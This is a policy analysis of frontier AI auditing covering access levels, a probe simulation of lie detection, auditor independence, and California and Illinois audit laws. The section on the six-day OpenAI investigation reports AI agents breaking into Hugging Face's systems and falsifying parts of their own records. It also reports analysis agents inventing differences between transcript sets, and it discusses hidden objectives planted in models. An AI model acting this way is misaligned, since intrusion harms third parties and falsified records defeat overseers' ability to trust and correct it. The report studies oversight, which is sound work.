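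In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and, with some investment, could reach AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible and, even with prompt investment, might not be ready until early and late 2027 respectively. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

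Actual engagements do not fit neatly into these levels. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored the models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, October 2026) reported a much closer arrangement at one company. Access can differ even between reviews of the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report, while METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive non-public data.

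### Access, queries and computing power

The four levels are based on the idea that more access leads to better conclusions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by simulating audits whose correct answers they already knew.

In each simulation, a small neural network called a probe took the place of the auditor. The researchers trained it on labelled examples and scored it on new ones. They varied how much of the audited model's computation the probe received, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, as a proxy for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

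A neural network computes its answer in successive layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the final answer. The next level added the model's raw score or word probabilities, and each later level added one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models were classifiers, small programs that make a yes-or-no prediction, here from five numbers. If f is the prediction and A marks the group, then:

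gap = |average of f where A = 1 − average of f where A = 0|

In the second task, a dishonest developer received one query and returned the model's answer to another. To make the swap hard to detect, the researchers chose the nearest input for which the model gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

The third task was to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a set of labelled conversations in which users asked whether a statement was true. In some, the model had a separate instruction to deceive the user. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got the same statement right.

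For the second and third tasks, the researchers used AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
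| Levels of access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 conversations with each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in total | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each one after it |
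| Effect of more queries | Average error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | AUROC rises, but little beyond 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Average error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest probes | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. More queries make the estimate more precise, and access to the hidden layers adds little.

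Manipulated answers are different because a bare yes or no contains no information about the input that produced it. With predictions alone, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries they had. The raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information about it that later layers lose.

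For lies, almost all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. Using text alone gave a score of 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule based on tests of one model could be too strict or too lax for another.

### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues looked for combinations of resources that gave equally good results. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, the company can offer more queries instead of more access. This worked for the fairness gap, where a large probe with 100 queries was already quite accurate without internal access.

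For lies, more data only partly made up for the lack of a hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. On Mistral, however, more data could make up for the missing layer. Probes with both 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer reached 0.98.

A small difference in AUROC can mean a large difference in how many lies a probe catches. Suppose a probe's suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies form two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies. The auditor would catch about 72% of the lies at an AUROC of 0.98, but only about 30% at 0.90.

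The result also depended on the kind of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. At 0.67, the same auditor would catch about 4% of lies. Some probes did no better than guessing when a model under pressure chose an answer other than its usual one. More training examples sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. A real auditor seldom has a labelled collection of a product's lies to train on, so this seriously limits what access to internals can achieve.

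The simulations are also much simpler than real audits. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used benchmark conversations with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Goyal and colleagues read many of their results from charts showing the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with a single run should expect to do somewhat worse. A better method, however, might get more out of the same resources. Their broad conclusion, that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each audit question, seems sound, but their exact figures are not suitable for copying into a regulation.

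An auditor can measure the invented chatbot's referral rate from its outputs, as with the fairness gap, so more varied conversations would probably help more than access to its hidden layers. If the auditor suspects that the operator recognises test accounts and sends them to a more careful model, the problem is more like the manipulation task. Another thousand conversations from the same accounts would not settle whether this is happening. The auditor would need the operator's routing records, or another way to confirm which model answered.

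Deep access may matter most when the auditor does not know what is wrong. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective planted in a model. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to API access did not. Goyal and colleagues always knew what their own probes were meant to detect, but the teams in the game had to work out what to look for. The API team's failure might reflect its skill rather than its access, and the result does not show whether weights or training data mattered more, because the other team had both. A child safety auditor would often do better to start with the training data, because a reward for long conversations might be obvious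 there and very hard to infer from a million replies.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case of inside access is an incident investigation, not a full audit. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They describe their terms and methods in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

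The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about the test and set the dates the investigation could cover. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. Someone auditing the company's safety would need answers to most of these excluded questions.

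The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running the model again under different conditions to test an explanation. They could still read what the agents had written, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of records. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how staff had put those records together.

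During the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To check how complete the set was, they took a random sample of messages that the agents had sent to each other and looked for the transcript each one came from. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced all but one of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set. They didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

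An auditor of the invented chatbot could similarly check the operator's file of flagged conversations by looking for planted test conversations.

The three investigators needed computing power as well as access, because even with the fuller records they could not read everything themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI gave them free use of the model, worth about $400,000, and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

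The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available. A model from another developer would have removed the conflict of interest but not the errors, and OpenAI would have had to let that model process its records.

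Under the agreement, the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on how to describe the redactions. The private report had over 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that any other redactions important to the conclusions are noted in the report. METR received free use of the model but no other payment. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its findings.

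Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI decided who investigated and what they saw. The first 285 transcripts support their objection, because if the investigation had ended on schedule after the first visit, it would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice, confirm the gap in its own records and fill most of it, but it did so voluntarily, and another company could have stopped after the first visit. The investigators saw more raw records than many auditors at assurance level AAL-1 would, but they had days instead of months and lacked an AAL-3 auditor's authority to examine whatever they chose.

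### The companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors can see. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. It names training data and model weights as property to protect. A thief with the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Even API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used an API to extract training data or to train a copy of a model. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors who work for several competitors might carry information between them, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material.

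These reasons are stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Security is a strong reason not to hand over weights, and most audits would lose little without them, because the auditor can run tests on the company's computers and take away only the results. In the simulated lie detection, one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit, so a company could compute that layer's values for the auditor's conversations without releasing the model. The auditor would then have to trust that the values were genuine. Goyal and colleagues think it is harder to fake many layers than a single answer, but checking the layers would take a capable probe and many samples.

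Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold crisis-test results or the name of the person who approved a release, since neither would help a competitor much. Training records are a harder case because the full training method is valuable, but an auditor of the invented chatbot may only need to know whether the operator rewarded long conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing from company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. One member of the audit team could read the training records at the operator's office and report only the answer. The drawback is that the rest of the team could not notice anything else in the records.

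User privacy justifies strict limits on who can access children's conversations and training data that includes them, but it is not a reason to withhold interviews with engineers or test results that contain no real child's words.

Technology may eventually make some of these compromises unnecessary. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. The software runs an evaluation on protected hardware and keeps each side's secrets from the other. By January 2026 they had used it only on small systems not in public use. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments to protect the auditor too, by preventing the company from watching the tests and training its model to pass them.

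They want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have been unfavourable. If the invented operator kept its model weights private but let the auditor run tests on the operator's computers, the auditor would have no reason to hold that against it. If it refused to show the crisis-test results from the week before a release, the auditor should not assume the chatbot had passed.

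## The auditor's independence: who selects, pays and edits

In most audits, the company under examination chooses the auditor, pays for the work and reads the report before anyone else. An auditor who treats a refusal as a bad result is therefore criticising a client. Readers can seldom check the evidence themselves, especially when it consists of children's private conversations, so how far they should trust the report depends partly on who could have influenced it.

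### How selection, payment and editing affect trust

Suppose half of all operators of children's chatbots have a good referral system, and a competent auditor approves 90% of the good systems and 20% of the poor ones (all figures here are invented). Out of 1,000 operators, 450 with good systems and 100 with poor ones would get a favourable report, so a parent who reads one can be 82% confident that the system is good.

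Now suppose each operator approaches three auditors and hires one who seems likely to approve. If the auditors judge independently, an operator with a poor system will find a willing auditor 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and an operator with a good system will almost always find one. A favourable report now justifies only 67% confidence that the system is good. The auditors are as honest and careful as before, but confidence falls because operators can choose the ones who make mistakes in their favour.

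Payment can bias the auditor's judgement. An auditor who wants next year's contract can write a favourable report without falsifying anything, for example by counting "Please talk to an adult you trust" as a referral or by calling nine failures isolated. If this leniency raised the share of poor systems that pass from 20% to 40%, a favourable report would justify 69% confidence in the system. A payer with the opposite interest, such as a group campaigning to ban companion chatbots, could bias the auditor against the system.

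An audit's scope can determine its result before the auditor starts work. If the contract covers only opening messages in English, the auditor may truthfully report no failures without testing a long conversation. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, warns that customers might mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Lawmakers can also set the scope too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

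Companies can also have different powers over the text. With a right to comment, the invented operator could point out a crisis banner that the auditor had overlooked, and the auditor would decide whether to change the report. With a right to redact, it could delete "9 of 301" and leave "some children received no referral". With a right of approval, it could block publication. An approval right can influence what the auditor writes even if the company never uses it, because the auditor knows the company could.

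Auditors can depend on a company without taking its money. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. In its report on four companies' internal models, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the process. It offered participants a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor especially relevant. Most of these choices are defensible individually, and METR stands by its conclusions. But with a silent exit, the public can't tell whether a company withdrew or never took part.

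### The dispute over publication in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outside evaluators should be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for these evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

In an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, called for evaluators to have the same access as a company's internal assessors, be able to reach its board and publish their results, and be safe from retaliation. It also asked each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities and perspectives. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell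 were among the signatories. The coalition includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. These groups may win work on the terms they proposed, so they are interested parties too.

The same day, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work directly but says that pooled or government funding would be better, and that neither exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so it does not meet even the weak requirement that a third-party auditor be neither the company nor its customer. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. It probably will, but Accenture also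 has reasons to avoid findings that would delay a model its own staff are waiting for.

The White House accord with AI companies followed on 29 September. As Desai points out, it does not specify who is qualified to make the outside assessments it calls for, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. These omissions matter even though Desai's firm would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors.

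On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control, in private talks with evaluators, over what the evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take them to rivals. Until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control, the two people said, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises these dates and the companies' replies.

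Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, their findings and what to publish, but new firms need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. The concern is reasonable, because a newcomer could mistake a fault in a test for a dangerous ability, but a right to comment would let Anthropic correct such mistakes without being able to block the report. New firms are also likely to be the least willing to argue with a client.

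METR's experience only partly fits Anthropic's distinction. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, but it still had the right to veto or redact the one that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. METR had taken on that work before the new arrangements and expected different terms in future.

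On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. For a review published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms evidently allowed METR to publish an unwelcome finding. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

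OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. The distinction matters because readers of a redacted report still get a conclusion and know that something is missing. But nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a right to remove confidential details could apply to almost any sentence. The size of a cut is also a poor guide to its importance, since deleting "9 of 301" removes only three words but most of the evidence. Disclosing whether a finding depends on a redaction, as METR does, is more useful than disclosing that large cuts were made.

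Two proposed protections against leaks could weaken the evaluators' independence. One would have company employees observe embedded teams. An engineer at the invented operator would be less likely to mention skipped crisis tests with a manager's colleague in the room. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks to rivals less likely, but an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

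### Independence rules in California and Illinois

Under California's SB 1119, the operator arranges the child safety audit, and nothing in the act lets the state choose the auditor. The act has two alternative sections on audits, and only the longer one has rules on independence (GovBuddy's text). The shorter one will almost certainly apply, because the governor has signed AB 1405, which creates the register of auditors. Auditors will then have to follow AB 1405's own independence rules (CalMatters' text).

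| | SB 1119, longer audit section | AB 1405, with SB 1119's shorter section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hires and pays | The operator | The operator |
| Payment tied to results | Forbidden | No express ban; "reasonable compensation" does not by itself count as a conflict |
| Financial interests | Neither side may have one in the other | Forbidden if likely to impair independence; the same test covers business, employment and other ties |
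| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Changing jobs | No specific rule | No auditor who held a relevant post at the operator in the past 12 months; no job talks during the audit |
| Pressure on the auditor | The operator must not compromise the auditor's independence | The auditor must remain impartial |
| Who enforces the rules | Public prosecutors, against the operator | A state agency, which can remove auditors from the register; the accountancy board, for accountants |

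AB 1405 is stricter in some ways. It would bar a consultant who designed the invented operator's crisis filter from auditing that filter, which the longer section of SB 1119 does not specifically forbid. AB 1405 does not ban payment by results, but this may matter little in practice, because a bonus for a favourable report would plainly threaten independence. Accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of AB 1405's list, and the AICPA's code already forbids contingent fees for this kind of work.

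AB 1405 regulates auditors but puts no matching duty on operators. If the invented operator threatened to withhold future work unless the auditor removed the nine failures from the report, an auditor who complied would break AB 1405, but the operator would not. An earlier draft of the act would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final act lets them start the day after they finish, as long as they did not discuss the job during the audit.

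The timing also seems to leave a gap. Operators of existing chatbots must complete their first audit by 1 January 2029, so many of those audits will take place in 2028. AB 1405's independence rules bind registered auditors, but the state has until that same day to open the register, and auditors don't have to be on it before then. If the register opens at the deadline, no detailed independence rules will govern the audits done in 2028. SB 1119 still defines the auditor as an "independent third-party auditor", which may be enough to disqualify someone with an obvious conflict, but it is much less clear whether that would rule out a consultant who hopes for more work.

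Illinois's SB 315 also leaves the developer to hire its own auditor. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the act sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing the audit's results. The coalition, a campaign group that helped word the bill, calls the audits independent but does not explain how the act handles conflicts of interest. An Illinois auditor's independence therefore depends on detailed rules about fees and outside ties, and a requirement to hire a third party cannot replace them.

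### Remedies and how they have worked elsewhere

Companies also hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so regulators have long looked for ways to limit the influence this gives them. Transparency Coalition recommends accounting firms as a model for AI auditors because they stake their reputations on each audit. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation had not stopped Andersen from approving them. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners in charge of the account had far more at stake than the firm as a whole.

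Accenture's size also offers only limited reassurance. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion, but it would still matter a great deal to the managers who run the evaluation.

**Assigned auditors and pooled funding.** A regulator could choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee from a fund to which all companies contribute. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool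 and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment tested the changes together, so it does not show whether assignment or funding would work alone.

Evidence from financial auditing supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. South Korea's regulator assigns auditors to certain companies. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does Auditor Designation by the Regulatory Authority Improve Audit Quality?*, found that these companies used fewer of the accounting adjustments that can make profits look higher than companies that chose their own auditors. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

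Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier to standardise than judging a chatbot. An assigned auditor might know nothing about children in crisis, and a fixed fee gives the auditor no reason to spend extra time on difficult conversations. To address these problems, a second team could regrade a random sample of the auditor's conversations, much as measurements were repeated in Gujarat. The fund could then stop assigning work to auditors whose grades were often wrong.

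**An overseer of auditors.** After Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the audits of listed companies and gets most of its money from a levy on those companies. Some countries long kept its inspectors out, so researchers could compare foreign auditors it could inspect with those it could not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and more often warned that a client might fail. Inspection has not made audits reliably good, though. In 2023, the board's staff found that nearly half of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for some part of the opinion, although they deliberately choose riskier audits to review.

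California's agency will have weaker powers. AB 1405 lets it investigate complaints about registered auditors but does not require routine inspections. An earlier draft of a companion bill, SB 813, would have created a commission to set audit standards and procedures for suspending auditors, according to a California Assembly analysis. Transparency Coalition reports that the enacted version calls for the agency to convene working groups on standards.

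Cost is one objection to a stronger overseer. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. That is small compared with the sums Anthropic and Accenture have announced, but AB 1405 lets the agency recover its costs from auditors. If 20 auditors registered and split that cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could drive out the small nonprofits that least need favours from AI companies. A levy on the AI companies would avoid this.

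**Cooling-off periods.** US law bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company for a year after one of its auditors leaves to become the company's chief executive or finance chief. Research on such moves is divided. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found more unusual accounting adjustments at companies that had hired former partners of their audit firm. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no decline in earnings quality. A similar one-year rule for AI audits would probably do little harm, but the evidence does not suggest that it would help as much as taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

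These remedies are all harder to apply when few people are qualified. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Under a rule like AB 1405's, that person could not audit their former area of work at Anthropic for a year, although they may know better than most where to look. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. Neither point removes the appearance of a conflict, so the report should disclose such ties for readers to weigh.

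Evaluators also have opinions about AI. Critics have singled out some METR staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Firms that sell AI services lean the other way, and commercial evaluators have a financial interest in how people define a good evaluation. Booz Allen, a contractor, told Curi that many existing evaluations lack critical components. It may be right, but it also sells evaluations to clients. An evaluator's outlook matters less when judging whether a model made a crisis referral, which two graders can check against a written rule, than when forecasting whether a future model might escape control. For forecasts, hiring several evaluators who disagree, as the open letter proposed, is probably better than searching for one without opinions.

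Publishing the evidence would reduce the need to trust anyone's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, and that companies do not yet make the structured claims an auditor could cleanly verify. The case for publishing is strong for test methods and results, because other researchers could find mistakes in them no matter who paid for the audit. It does not fully apply to the nine real conversations that had no referral, because publishing them could expose the children who wrote them.

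## What public audit summaries must say and what they may leave out

Most people will read only the public summary of an AI product's audit, a short account of the results. Parents of children who use the invented chatbot would look for it on the operator's website. SB 1119 requires the operator to post one but sets almost no rules for what goes in it.

### Three accounts of the same audit

Under the version of SB 1119's audit section that will almost certainly apply, one audit leads to three documents.

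| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Deadline | Required contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full report | The auditor | The operator, and the Attorney General if there is cause to request it | 30 business days after a request | Policies, mitigations and how they were tested, controls, material deviations, and an assessment of the controls |
| Summary for the Attorney General | The operator | The Attorney General | 30 business days after the operator receives the report | The auditor's findings on each of those subjects |
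| Public summary | The operator | Anyone | 90 days after the operator receives the report | The results of the auditor's assessment, at a "high level" |

In GovBuddy's text of the act, a responsible officer of the company must attest that the Attorney General's summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The act requires no such attestation for the public summary. It also does not expressly require the public summary to give a failure rate, describe a test or name the model version.

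Suppose the auditor of the invented chatbot delivers a report on 2 October 2028. It records 12 failures in 1,000 test conversations, and nine missing referrals among the 301 real conversations in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts. On 31 December the operator posts this: "An independent auditor assessed our child safety controls. It found that we have a crisis protocol and that our staff follow it. It also identified areas for improvement, which we are addressing." The whole statement could be true, and it probably satisfies the act. An operator that hid an adverse conclusion would probably breach the duty to describe the results, but "areas for improvement" can refer to nine children who got no helpline number. By the time parents read the summary, the operator would have changed the chatbot about 490 more times.

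One audit may cover several comparable chatbots, which makes a vague summary even less informative. If the operator's three chatbots each went through 1,000 tests, and two had no failures while the third had 36, the combined failure rate would be 1.2%. A parent whose child used the third chatbot would want to know that its own rate was 3.6%.

The Attorney General learns more than the public, because the operator must summarise the findings on material deviations. But the Attorney General needs cause to ask for the full report. The operator's summary may be the main evidence of cause, though complaints from parents, press reports and outside tests could also provide it. When the operator hands over the report, it may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, and must tell the Attorney General the basis for them. The public summary needs no such rule because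 the operator leaves material out without showing readers where.

The report becomes confidential once the Attorney General receives it, although prosecutors in that office may use it for enforcement. The act does not expressly extend this confidentiality to operators' summaries. California's public records law covers writings held by state agencies unless an exemption applies, so a journalist could request the Attorney General's copy of the summary of the invented audit and perhaps learn about the nine children. The Attorney General might refuse under another exemption, and the operator might argue that a summary of a confidential report must also be confidential.

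### What legislators removed from the bill

Under an earlier version, the public would have had access to much more information. According to an Assembly Judiciary Committee analysis for a hearing on 16 June 2026, the Attorney General would have published an annual report from 2028, with a high-level summary of each audit, compliance rates, deficiencies, trends and recommendations. Qualified researchers could have studied anonymised, aggregated audit data. Anyone reporting an incident to an operator could have read high-level summaries of other people's reports.

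None of this is in the text that the Senate accepted on 31 August, so legislators removed it during the eleven weeks in between. GovBuddy's short description of the act, marked as verified on 15 September, still mentions the annual public report, but the full text on the same page does not. An operator's summary could be wrong in the same way if someone wrote it from a draft of the audit report and never updated it.

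The act gives no reason for the removal. Its stated reason for keeping the reports confidential is to protect companies' proprietary information, but that cannot fully explain the removal, because the June version already made the reports confidential and still provided for an annual public report. The industry objections quoted in the committee's analysis concerned overlapping laws, the cost to start-ups and a shortage of qualified auditors.

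The cuts suggest that legislators wanted to reduce the Attorney General's workload. By the end of August, they had also removed the office's duties to certify auditors and write audit regulations, but kept its channel for consumer complaints. This is only an inference, but it explains the changes better than a wish for secrecy does.

Whatever the reason, when an audit's data isn't published, people also lose the chance to compare it with other audits. With data from 20 audits, a researcher could find patterns that a parent reading 20 separately worded summaries could not, such as an auditor that never reports a deviation or a fault shared by chatbots built on the same model.

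### Illinois and the redacted report

Illinois's SB 315, the audit law for large frontier developers, requires both a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The redacted copy matters more because it preserves the auditor's wording, which lets readers check the summary, and shows roughly how much is missing and from which part. If the developer removed three pages from a chapter on monitoring and nothing from any other, readers would at least know to ask about monitoring.

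The state also withholds some of the evidence. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act exempts specified information from Illinois's freedom of information law. The act also directs the state's emergency management agency to prepare annual reports, a task that California took away from its Attorney General.

The value of a redacted report depends on the grounds for redaction and on whether the company has to explain what it removed. California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, addresses both for the safety documents that developers publish. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.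 "Public safety" could cover a great deal, so the main check on redaction is the duty to explain, which lets readers question an unlikely reason, such as a claim that a crisis-test result is a trade secret.

The public will therefore see more of an Illinois audit, which centres on catastrophic risk, than of a California audit of a chatbot that talks to children. This difference is hard to justify on privacy grounds. A child safety audit may draw on children's conversations, but a redacted report could leave them out, and the act's own finding mentions only companies' information.

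### Older rules for public reports

Accountants have long produced a restricted report and a public one from the same work. The public SOC 3 report contains the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, and a short description of the system's boundaries and main commitments. It leaves out the detailed tests and results listed in the restricted Type 2 SOC 2 report.

Suppose an accountant samples 25 of the invented operator's releases and finds that one had no safety review, but concludes that another control would have caught any fault. The SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports would contain the same clean opinion, but only the SOC 2 report would list the exception. A customer reading the SOC 2 report could work out that up to 17.6% of all releases might have lacked a review, but a parent reading the SOC 3 report wouldn't have the information to do so. SOC 3 is still better than SB 1119's public summary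 in one respect, because the auditor writes the opinion.

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies to publish the audit report itself. This requirement applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is wholly positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures, and the company must explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. EU audit rules require the auditor to state the criteria, methods and conclusion for each obligation, so a failure on one is not averaged with the results for the others.

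Companies must publish the report within three months of receiving it. They may remove confidential information, details that would weaken security, and material that could harm users, but regulators get the complete version with reasons for each removal. The process is slow. The first audits looked at conduct from August 2023 onwards and were published in November 2024, and the invented chatbot would have changed about 2,500 times in those 15 months.

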